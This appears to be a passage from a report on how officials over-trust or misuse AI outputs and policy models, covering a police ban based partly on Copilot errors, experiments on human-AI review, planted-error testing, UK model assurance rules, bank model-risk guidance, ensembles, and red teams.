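Several people could have caught the errors. The force's intelligence commander was not involved in the written report, and some of its contents had not passed through his unit. The police also had official Dutch reports that contradicted the false claims. Their written report accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, it was a Maccabi fan who ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

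The advisory group could have compared the police account with the public record. But Cooke notes that an unusually large number of senior officers attended its meetings and argued so forcefully that members had little choice but to accept the ban. The Home Affairs Committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The request gave the police eight days to justify a decision the public was already criticising, and an officer who found a reason to doubt the ban in that time would have embarrassed his own force.

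The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because it first appeared in the report eight days later. The AI material in the letter of 10 October is harder to rule out as a cause. The police didn't repeat the letter's errors at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke says the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. Even so, the chair's request of 9 October shows that the police preferred a ban before they sent the letter. They also had strong intelligence from early September that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. They would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot.

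Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee both blamed confirmation bias. Local Government Lawyer quotes the MPs' conclusion that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban". The errors fit this explanation, since seven of the eight that Cooke listed made the fans or the disorder look worse than the evidence supported. At least one of those seven had a human source, as the chief constable later described the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed as a "professional assumption". If the errors had come only from an unreliable search tool, some would probably have made the fans look better.

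Two councillors in the group had campaigned against the match, and the MPs could not be confident that the decision was free of political influence. Cooke found no evidence that political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers.

Automation bias probably played some part in how the police wrote the report. Someone copied a match into an official document without looking it up, and senior officers approved it. It is unclear whether staff would have checked a Copilot result that made Maccabi's fans look harmless. If they would have, this was selective adherence. A full record of their searches could help settle this by showing what they asked and which answers they left out.

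The false report could most easily have changed the fresh decision on 24 October. The chair said the group would rely on the report, but nobody knows whether an accurate version would have led members to lift the ban. By then, lifting it would have meant reversing their own public decision as well as rejecting police advice.

The police case shows how slowly blame can reach people who accept a bad output. In August 2026, the police conduct watchdog for England and Wales said it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation, which is not over, began only after journalists, MPs and inspectors had examined the ban, and few routine decisions get that much attention.

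Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has since banned AI from similar intelligence work. But the original use was already unauthorised, and the chief constable twice told MPs that AI had not produced the error. A ban may only make staff less willing to admit where a claim came from.

This case is closer to a policy simulation than the two benefit scandals are. Copilot supplied facts rather than a projection, but decision-makers received them in a briefing, as they would a simulation's results. They also had one important choice to make, with no similar cases to learn from.

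### Models chosen for their answers

A government can get a convenient estimate from a policy simulation without asking anyone to falsify it. It can choose the modellers or the assumptions, keep asking for new versions until one suits it, or publish only the result it likes.

Suppose three teams estimate how much a reform will save. The true saving is £2 billion, and each team's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of £500 million. If a minister always publishes the highest of the three, she will announce about £2.4 billion on average, even though none of the teams is biased. Officials who later use the published figure to plan a budget may over-trust it in good faith, because they don't know about the other two estimates.

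The dates of documents are often the best evidence that a model was used as political cover. If a minister promised a reform in March and analysts ran the model in June, the model was not the reason for the promise. Discarded results are also evidence, especially if nobody recorded a technical reason for rejecting them. The most convenient model may also be the best one, but a minister who had a good reason for choosing it should be able to give that reason.

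How a minister treats the same model when its answer changes can also help show whether she over-trusts it or is using it as cover. She might dismiss DWP's first poverty estimate because the model ignores people who return to work, then approvingly quote the July estimate, which showed poverty falling. Both estimates have the same omission, so she would be using the model as cover. If she over-trusted the model, she would have accepted both.

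A model's effect on each part of a decision sometimes has to be judged separately. New York would probably have closed fire companies even without the RAND team's models. The models may therefore have greatly influenced which neighbourhoods lost their fire engines while having little effect on the decision to cut.

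## Changing how an official receives and reviews advice

Even an official with enough time and a fair manager may follow wrong advice. Her agency can try to prevent this by changing when she sees the advice, what comes with it and what she must do before accepting it. Researchers have tested these changes almost entirely on advice about individual cases, usually with members of the public who judged a series of similar cases online.

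### What a human reviewer adds

Many agencies leave the final decision to a person because they assume that a person and a model will do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

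When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks.

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
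| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, an agency gains most from reviewers who could do the job without the model.

These results don't justify removing reviewers. The experimenters had an answer key to show whether the people or the AI did better, but an agency often has none. The experiments also measured performance on a task, not whether anybody could explain a refusal to a claimant. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. An agency could instead have software compare a claimant's declared income with his payslips while a caseworker phones his landlord. Only three of the experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance, too few to show whether this works.

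Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with an AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Dividing the work was associated with better results this time, but the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the match with the 2024 results is more convincing than any single figure.

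### Judging the case before seeing the advice

An official who sees a score first may look for reasons to agree with it. If she records her own judgement first, a disagreement with the score is a sign that she should look again.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with 1,156 people who judged criminal defendants and 732 who judged borrowers. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated the chance that a defendant would be arrested or miss court before trial, or that a borrower would default. Each estimate earned a score:

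score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People with no algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who recorded their own estimate first: before seeing the algorithm's | 0.772 | 0.799 |
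| The same people, after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

When participants recorded their own estimate first, their final score was higher by 0.008 for predictions about defendants and 0.011 for predictions about borrowers than when they saw the algorithm's estimate at the start. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. About 32% of the defendants were arrested or missed court, so answering 30% every time would have scored 0.78, the same as the best group of participants.

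Most of that group's advantage over people with no algorithm existed before they saw the algorithm's estimate for each case. Green and Chen think these participants had learned the task from the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases.

Recording an estimate before seeing the algorithm's had a clearer effect on racial bias. People who saw the algorithm's estimate at once tended to adjust it upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones. The two adjustments differed by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points among people who recorded their own estimate first. But this second group still didn't learn to give the algorithm's good estimates more weight than its bad ones.

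This change requires the official to make one extra judgement per case. That adds little work if she has to read the whole file anyway, but a lot if the agency bought the model to spare her from reading it.

### Making people pause

Cognitive forcing is a step in the workflow that makes a person think before seeing or accepting advice. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment that tested three versions with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

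| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with an explanation and a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

People followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions with a forcing step, compared with 64% without one, and the three versions did not differ significantly. But overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and fell by about five where it was right, and these effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right three times as often. Even with a forcing step, people did far worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI.

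Participants also found the forcing steps more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so an agency that chose its software by staff preference might choose badly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests such steps in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. An agency might therefore reserve forcing steps for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

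### Explanations and confidence levels

An explanation helps a person catch an AI's mistakes if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI that was right 80% of the time told participants which of four exits to take. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

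Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, it made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Writing the route out as a list of directions worked no better than giving no explanation.

A language model's explanations are usually in prose, which is more like the list of directions than the highlighted route. When a system recommends refusing a claimant an advance, a caseworker could check the recommendation faster if the system opened the claimant's bank statement at the relevant payment than if it gave three paragraphs of reasons.

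In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed wrong advice. But software that can detect an illegal move could correct it, so the closest practical equivalent is a warning that two documents conflict when the software can't determine which is right.

Experiments offer little support for showing officials a model's confidence levels, although these could make checking easier by showing an official where to look. In the meal study, adding a confidence percentage to uncertain suggestions made no significant difference. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI did together. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from an AI that gave explanations, but only in comparison with people working alone. Explanations would produce the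 same result if they merely persuaded people to follow a good model more often.

### Practice with failures, and reasons to check

Trainers can show officials a system's failures instead of only warning that it might fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported that people who had experienced failures while training on a simulated control system later checked its advice more thoroughly, though they were still not fully vigilant. Participants in the maze experiments had also seen the AI make mistakes in practice, but they still followed some of its wrong advice. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues studied deferred less than the public, but they were not randomly assigned to military training, so the training may not explain the difference.

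Feedback can make judgement worse. Green and Chen's participants who learned the real outcome after each estimate scored lower than those who received the same advice without feedback (0.751 compared with 0.774 for defendants). After seeing one outcome, many moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%, as if each case had been certain. A caseworker who learns that one suspicious claim was honest could make the same mistake. Her trainer should discuss whether the evidence in the file justified her decision, as well as the outcome.

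Accountability gives an official a reason to check a model's output. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Reminding officials that they are responsible may not be enough, since stressing responsibility had no significant effect in the hiring study that Romeo and Conti reviewed. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) tested accountability with 40 people in a task shared with an AI. Accountability made people share more resources, which may be good teamwork but doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes.

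Larger rewards for correct answers can also help. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that, in the largest mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But in the same experiment, highlighting the route had more than twice the effect, measured on the scale of the researchers' statistical models. An agency should probably make advice easier to check before it pays people more to check it.

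Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* points out that paying for vigilance also becomes more expensive as systems improve. If an agency pays a reviewer £50 for each mistake she catches when 10% of recommendations are wrong, it would have to pay her £500 per mistake to give her the same incentive when only 1% are wrong. Wharton recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that people know when to check it. Any reward should also fall when a reviewer rejects correct advice, or she could earn the most by rejecting everything.

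### Assistants that give the answer

The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes, whereas an official may use the same assistant for years. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, an answer, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that his research found people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers. This reliance made them less able to notice even obvious errors the tools later made. The 2026 article gives no figures, so it does not show how large the effect was.

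Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* raises a similar concern, based on a three-month study of chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those given only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%. This casts doubt on the button in the meal experiment, because having to click for advice may make people think for 15 minutes, but they may click without thinking after three months.

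People can also lose the skill they need to check a system. In a study described by the MIT Media Lab, a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. The 67 participants judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or manipulated, according to AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*. By the fourth week, they did 15.3% worse on new items without help, and about a quarter believed they had improved. We would need to know how people would have done over four weeks without a chatbot to tell how much of this decline it caused.

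A language model can also play devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's recommendations more appropriately when a language model argued against those recommendations. But a model can argue just as fluently against good advice. If most of the advice is right, the objections are worth having only if they are much more persuasive when the advice is wrong.

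### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency can test any of these measures by putting known errors in its reviewers' queue. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose an agency gives reviewers 1,000 test recommendations. It has deliberately made 50 of them wrong and confirmed that the other 950 are right. If reviewers accept 20 of the 50 wrong ones, their wrong-advice acceptance rate is 40%. The agency then introduces a forcing step and repeats the test with new cases.

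| | Before the forcing step | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 50) | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 950) | 19 (2%) | 95 (10%) |
| Total mistakes | 39 | 105 |

An agency that measured only the first row would think the forcing step had worked, even though its reviewers now make more than twice as many mistakes overall. The results would be even worse on live cases if real errors are rarer than planted ones. If 1% of 10,000 live recommendations are wrong, reviewers using the forcing step will catch 20 more errors but reject 792 more correct recommendations. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 40 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

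When reviewers accept 20 of 50 planted errors, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so a fall to 35% in the next test could easily be due to chance. If ten reviewers share the queue, each sees only about five planted errors, which is far too few to rank them, so the agency should use the test to judge its procedures rather than its staff.

The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, and a reviewer must be able to detect them from the file. They should include cases where the system fails to flag a problem, such as a claim with an obviously false address. The agency should also report the most harmful errors separately, because average gains can hide rare but severe failures, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns. To find out how many errors the advice causes, the agency needs some reviewers to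 judge the same files without the advice.

Reviewers may be more alert than usual if planted errors are more frequent than real ones. A single test would then overstate how well they normally catch errors. A permanent programme could benefit from this effect, because frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking.

No real claimant should lose money because of a test. The agency can use copies of closed claims that it has already investigated thoroughly, with identifying details changed. Its software should label each test case without showing the reviewer, and block any payment, letter or fraud referral that the decision would trigger. The reviewer should learn the correct answer as soon as she has decided. The agency must also keep test decisions out of the data it uses to retrain the model, which could otherwise learn to repeat the planted errors on real claims.

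Tests take time away from real claimants. At five minutes each, 1,000 test cases would take 83 hours, so an agency might use 50 wrong recommendations and 150 right ones instead. It should count this work towards reviewers' targets and tell them that tests take place, though not which cases are tests. Tests that use closed files may also underestimate caseworkers who catch mistakes by talking to people, because they can't phone the landlord in a fictional claim.

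### A minister with one simulation

These experiments do not show whether any of the measures would help a minister who reads a single policy simulation. The most promising measures are those that do not depend on practice with many similar cases.

Writing down an expected range before seeing the model's estimate is probably the easiest change to make. Before a briefing on a benefit reform, a minister might write that she expects it to push between 20,000 and 80,000 people into poverty, and that she would change the policy if the number were above 150,000. If the model's estimate is 250,000, she has to ask whether the model has left something out or she has misunderstood her own reform. Without the note, she could persuade herself that she had expected a large number and had already decided to accept it.

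Green and Chen's results support this idea only weakly, because most of the improvement seems to have come from learning over many cases. A minister also has stronger views than someone judging strangers' loans, so she might treat her own range as the standard and dismiss any estimate outside it (selective adherence). Her advisers could reduce this risk by writing down their own ranges separately, so that she can see whether hers is unusual. They may be reluctant if opponents could later publish their guesses.

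Other measures would need more adaptation.

| Measure | How it might work for one simulation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | The minister receives the assumptions and omissions a day before the result | She may not read them |
| Explanations | Analysts work through one household and show how the result changes under another assumption | They can show only the assumptions they have thought of |
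| Practice with failures | Officials brief her on an old simulation that went wrong | One example may make her distrust every model |
| Accountability | She signs a note explaining why she relied on the estimate or departed from it | People may judge her by the outcome rather than her reasons |
| Planted errors | Her team reviews a fictional reform whose briefing contains a deliberate mistake | There will be too few tests to calculate a reliable rate |

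Officials should never plant an error in a real briefing, even if they intend to correct it the same day, because the minister might repeat the wrong figure in Parliament before they can tell her.

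## How institutions check and challenge models

A minister can write down her expectations, read every assumption and still miss a mistake in a formula, because she can't check formulas herself. Someone else has to find it before the result reaches her. Governments and banks have set up checks for this, mostly for policy simulations and financial forecasts, so they are more relevant to her problem than the experiments on single cases. But the evidence that these checks work is weaker, because hardly anyone has run a controlled test.

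### A rail contract and a loan

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport announced plans to let a company called First run trains on the West Coast Main Line instead of its rival Virgin. Seven weeks later the transport secretary cancelled the competition. The government agreed to repay the four bidders' costs, estimated at £40 million, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

Mondaq's *InterCity West Coast Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* explains that, under a new scheme, the winning bidder's yearly payments to the government would rise and fall with national income. If the department thought a bidder might go bust, it could make the parent company promise a loan, and the trouble began with this loan. Officials told bidders they would use a model to calculate how large the loan had to be to keep the risk of default below a set maximum.

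They didn't keep to this. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that a committee of senior officials set the loans according to its own view of a suitable amount, and treated the bidders inconsistently. Outside lawyers raised a concern within days, but the minister still received an inaccurate account of how officials had produced the figures. She may have trusted the loan figures because she thought a model had determined them, when the committee had.

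The model also had technical flaws, and the choices behind it were hard to trace. A diagram in the Department for Transport's *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report* shows three different figures for how strongly rail revenue responds to national income. The adjusted bids used 1.8, the model used 1.4 and the franchise agreement used 1.25. A 5% fall in national income cuts revenue by 9% at 1.8 and by 7% at 1.4. Some of the differences were deliberate, since the 1.25 corresponded to the model's 1.4. But a reviewer would need a record of who chose each figure, and why, to tell which differences were intended and which were mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) blamed unclear roles, stretched resources and inadequate quality assurance.

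### Four roles and an assumptions log

The government asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out whether other departments had the same problem. His report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), recommended checks in proportion to the risk, one named senior owner for each important model, and disclosure whenever a deadline had prevented proper checks. The organisations his team interviewed also wanted analysts to be able to say no when someone relied on a model more than was justified. One department held regular meetings at which every modeller had to explain an example of an error.

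The Treasury published the first AQuA Book, the government's manual on checking analysis, in 2015. The Government Analysis Function issued a new edition in July 2025, which divides the work among four roles.

| Role | Main duties | Example for a benefit reform |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Sets the question, agrees the approach and respects the limits of the result | The policy official who needs a poverty estimate |
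| Analyst | Designs and runs the analysis and tests it | An economist in the department |
| Assurer | Reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors | An economist from another team |
| Approver | Questions both of them and signs the work off | The chief economist |

One person can fill several of these roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. This is one of the few rules in the manual with no exceptions for quick or simple work. The stakes determine how independent the assurer must be, from a colleague to an external auditor.

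The Government Analysis Function calls this principle proportionality. Officials should judge how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, then check new, complex or far-reaching analysis more thoroughly. Analysts can seldom reduce the harm, so they focus mostly on making errors less likely. The manual also allows lighter checks where a model supplies only part of the evidence for a decision. That is reasonable, but almost any department can say that its model was only one consideration. The "principal basis" test in the US inventory of AI systems has the same weakness. The manual partly addresses this by expecting thorough checks of the evidence as a whole.

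The assumptions log could do the most to stop uncertainty disappearing on its way to a minister. It records each assumption, its effect on the result, how reliable it is, and who made it and signed it off. In the epidemic example, where 12,000 people needed hospital beds at the peak, one entry might read like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | People halve their contacts and keep this up |
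| Effect | If they tire after a month, the peak rises from 12,000 patients to 25,000 |
| Reliability | Low, since there are only three weeks of data |
| Reason | This version fits the early data better |
| Made and signed off by | Lead modeller, 2 March; chief analyst, 4 March |

The 25,000 appears in the log beside the assumption that hides it, rather than in an appendix, so the person who signed that line can't easily say later that nobody mentioned it.

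### Black boxes and shared models

An assurer can't trace a black-box model's reasoning, so the 2025 edition puts more weight on design and on expert review of the outputs. The commissioner and the analyst should first discuss whether such a model suits the problem. The analyst should hold back some data for a final test, set up automatic checks for odd behaviour and decide in advance when the model needs retraining. After delivery, someone may report regularly on how well the model is working, because a model trained on old data can get worse as conditions change.

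This works well for a fraud classifier, which an agency can test on claims it has already investigated. For a pre-trained model, the manual suggests comparing its outputs with known answers. There are no known answers for a language model that simulates how landlords would respond to an unprecedented rent cap, and the manual offers little else for that case. Its advice on black boxes at the analysis stage consists of three short points.

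When several teams use the same model for related purposes, each may assume that another has checked that it suits their purpose. For these multi-use models, the manual suggests a steering group with a senior member from every major group of users, and tests after each change to check that the parts still fit together. It also warns that people are more likely to use such a model outside its intended scope. An analyst can set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the model without a review, and the university's evacuation simulation would benefit from such a date.

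### What the auditors found

The best evidence on whether departments follow these rules is the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022). The NAO's auditors counted 962 business-critical models in 17 departments, then examined 12 case studies in four departments, including DWP. All of the case-study models had been signed off for use, but some did not meet their own department's standards.

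The weak point of these checks was the reviewers' independence. All the second reviewers in the DWP case studies, and most of those at the tax authority and the education department, worked in the same team as the model's analysts. Some took no part in running the model, but others did. Officials said that commissioners sometimes allowed too little time and money for proper checks, so the pressure that stops a caseworker from opening a file also affects modellers.

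Independent reviewers can find errors that a modelling team has missed. When auditors examined one department's accounts for 2020–21, they found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. Colleagues within the modelling teams had already reviewed the calculations. The department corrected both errors before publishing its accounts. This is good evidence that independent review finds mistakes, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes would change a decision.

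Outsiders cannot review a model without information about it, and the auditors found no public information on 45 of the 75 important models they searched for. Departments had published details of uncertainty for four models, and had not published any of the models themselves. No single body was responsible for standards across government, and the Treasury did not know how far departments were following them.

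The audit predates the 2025 edition, so compliance may have improved. The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) says departments should publish a list of their business-critical models every year. They can leave a model out for reasons such as national security or the risk that people would change their behaviour if they knew about it. The second reason makes sense for a fraud model, whose targets could learn to avoid detection, but it would be a weak reason to leave out a model that estimates poverty.

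Some departments have done more than the rules require. The energy department trains reviewers on a model with deliberately planted errors, which tests their skill without the risk of a planted error reaching a minister. After the education department made a mistake in schools' funding allocations for 2024–25, it published an independent review of why its checks had failed.

### Effective challenge in banks

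The West Coast competition lacked what American bank supervisors call "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to have informed, objective people look for a model's limitations and get it changed where necessary. These reviewers needed the competence to find flaws, incentives to look for them and enough influence to make someone act. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a quick approval lacks the incentive, and if the trading desk can ignore a junior reviewer's objections, that reviewer has too little influence.

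The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirm that the other two bank regulators also rescinded their versions. The new text keeps effective challenge but defines it by expertise, independence, and standing and influence. The definition no longer includes incentives, though the guidance mentions them elsewhere as a source of conflicts of interest. The omission matters because a reviewer can be fully independent and still have no reason to look hard for problems.

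The new guidance is also gentler, since supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI, because the technology is new and changing fast. A government that copied this scope would exempt both Robodebt's income averaging and a population of citizens simulated with generative AI.

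Guidance doesn't guarantee that anyone will challenge a model effectively. In 2012, a year after SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the review of a new risk model had not been rigorous enough. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the trades look safer. This one failure doesn't prove that effective challenge is useless, but banks don't publish the losses their reviewers prevented, so the case for it rests more on good sense than on measured results.

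### Rival models

A second team can also build its own model and compare the results. Analysts call the combined results of several models an ensemble.

Epidemic forecasting offers the best test of ensembles. From April 2020, dozens of American teams sent weekly forecasts of Covid deaths to a shared hub, which combined them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that the ensemble was more consistently accurate than the individual models. About a third of the models evaluated did no better than a simple baseline in which deaths stayed at their latest level. An official who had picked one team by reputation could easily have chosen one of those. However, errors were several times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead, and policies usually need longer-range forecasts.

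A sister project, closer to policy simulation, asked teams to project what would happen over several months under set scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton et al., 2023) found that the ensemble was again more reliable than any single model as long as the scenario's assumptions held. On average they held for 22 weeks, until an unexpected variant arrived. Averaging the teams' results could not correct for the missing variant because all the teams had started from the same scenarios. Both studies measured the accuracy of projections, not whether officials made better decisions with them.

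How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose every model has a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error of an average of *n* models is then

*s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*)

Suppose the models estimate what a reform will save, and each has a typical error of £500 million.

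| | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Mostly shared errors (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread between models | £500 million | £224 million |
| Typical error of an average of 5 | £224 million | £458 million |
| Typical error of an average of 100 | £50 million | £448 million |

The models with shared errors agree with each other much more closely, but their average is twice as far from the true value. A minister who saw five such similar estimates would probably feel more confident in them, with less reason to be. Adding another 95 models with the same shared errors would hardly help her. The Federal Reserve therefore tells banks to treat reliance on common data, assumptions or methods as a risk in itself.

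Suppose a housing ministry asks five contractors to simulate how landlords would respond to a rent cap. The contractors write different personas and prompts, and all five report that few landlords would sell. If they all used the same language model, their results are closer to one finding than five. Varying the prompts can show which answers depend on wording, but it won't reveal an error about landlords that the model learned in training.

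Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions with right answers, not simulated citizens, but its findings are a good reason not to treat results from different models as independent evidence. The ministry should ask every contractor which language model it used, and at least one of the five studies should use a source other than a language model, such as a survey of landlords or records from a city that has already capped rents.

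### Auditing the question

Five models built in good faith can also all address the same badly chosen question. Andrea Saltelli, who led the manifesto for modest models, developed sensitivity auditing with colleagues to deal with this problem. Ordinary sensitivity analysis tests how a model's output changes when its inputs vary. An auditor also asks who chose the question, whose interests the framing serves, which assumptions are unstated, whether anyone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty, and whether the people affected would recognise the problem as described.

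Auditors conducting a sensitivity audit of New York's fire models would have questioned the use of response times as a proxy and asked firefighters in the Bronx what they expected. The audit might not have saved any fire companies, since the firefighters' union sued and lost.

Saltelli and others have applied the method to several well-known models and indicators and found questionable assumptions. But no trial seems to have compared decisions made with and without an audit. Auditors also frame problems in their own ways, so two auditors might object to quite different things.

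### Red teams and real dissenters

A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan or a model, often by thinking as an opponent would. It might look for ways a fraudster could evade a classifier, or for events that would make a forecast fail.

In the American military's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which played the enemy, and sank much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and carried on, with restrictions on what his side could do. They had some reason to continue, since thousands of people were waiting to practise other parts of the plan. But Van Riper complained that the rest of the exercise was scripted to let the American side win. He had the competence and incentive that effective challenge requires, but not the influence.

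An easier method is to ask someone in the meeting to play devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, compared groups in which one member truly held a minority view with groups in which someone argued it as a role. The real dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any version of the devil's advocate. Nemeth's related work suggests that people may respond to a role-player by strengthening the case for what they already believe. They know the role-player doesn't mean what she says, so they don't have to consider whether she is right.

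An assigned critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups given only an expert's recommendation. This is compatible with Nemeth's finding if Schwenk's result is about having a critic at all and Nemeth's is about which kind of critic works better. Most of these experiments used students or invented problems, and Nemeth measured the ideas people produced rather than whether a policy turned out well.

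A department can therefore begin by looking for someone who already disagrees. In the franchise competition, the outside lawyers raised a concern they actually held, but they had no way to take it to the minister. If everyone present agrees, assigning someone to argue the other side is a reasonable substitute, provided that person has time to read the model's documents first.

### Forecasts and what followed

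All these methods are meant to find mistakes before a decision. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) also looks for them afterwards, in published reports that compare its forecasts with what happened. According to the National Audit Office, these reports cover some departments' models as well as the OBR's own.

A useful evaluation separates the reasons for an error. Suppose forecasters expected a tax to raise £100 billion and it raised £94 billion. A tax cut made after the forecast explains £2 billion of the shortfall, and lower wages than expected explain another £3 billion. Only the remaining £1 billion suggests a fault in the model of the tax itself, so replacing that model would do little good, and the wage forecast deserves attention first.

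Such reports can change a model, though slowly. After 2010 the OBR repeatedly forecast that British productivity growth would recover, and its evaluations repeatedly recorded that growth had not recovered. The OBR cut the forecast substantially in 2017. Seven years is a long time to correct an assumption that affects every budget, but without a published record the delay would have been much harder to see and easier to prolong.

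Some evidence suggests that independent forecasters reduce bias. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that governments' budget forecasts tended to be too optimistic, but less so in countries where an independent body produced forecasts. Those countries may differ in other ways, and independence and published evaluation often occur together, so the study can't show which of the two reduced the bias.

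Forecast evaluation is less useful for a policy simulation, because nobody can observe both outcomes it compares. DWP could still check parts of its poverty model, such as its forecast of benefit caseloads, against the actual figures. A model that gets caseloads wrong is unlikely to be right about the difference between two policies.

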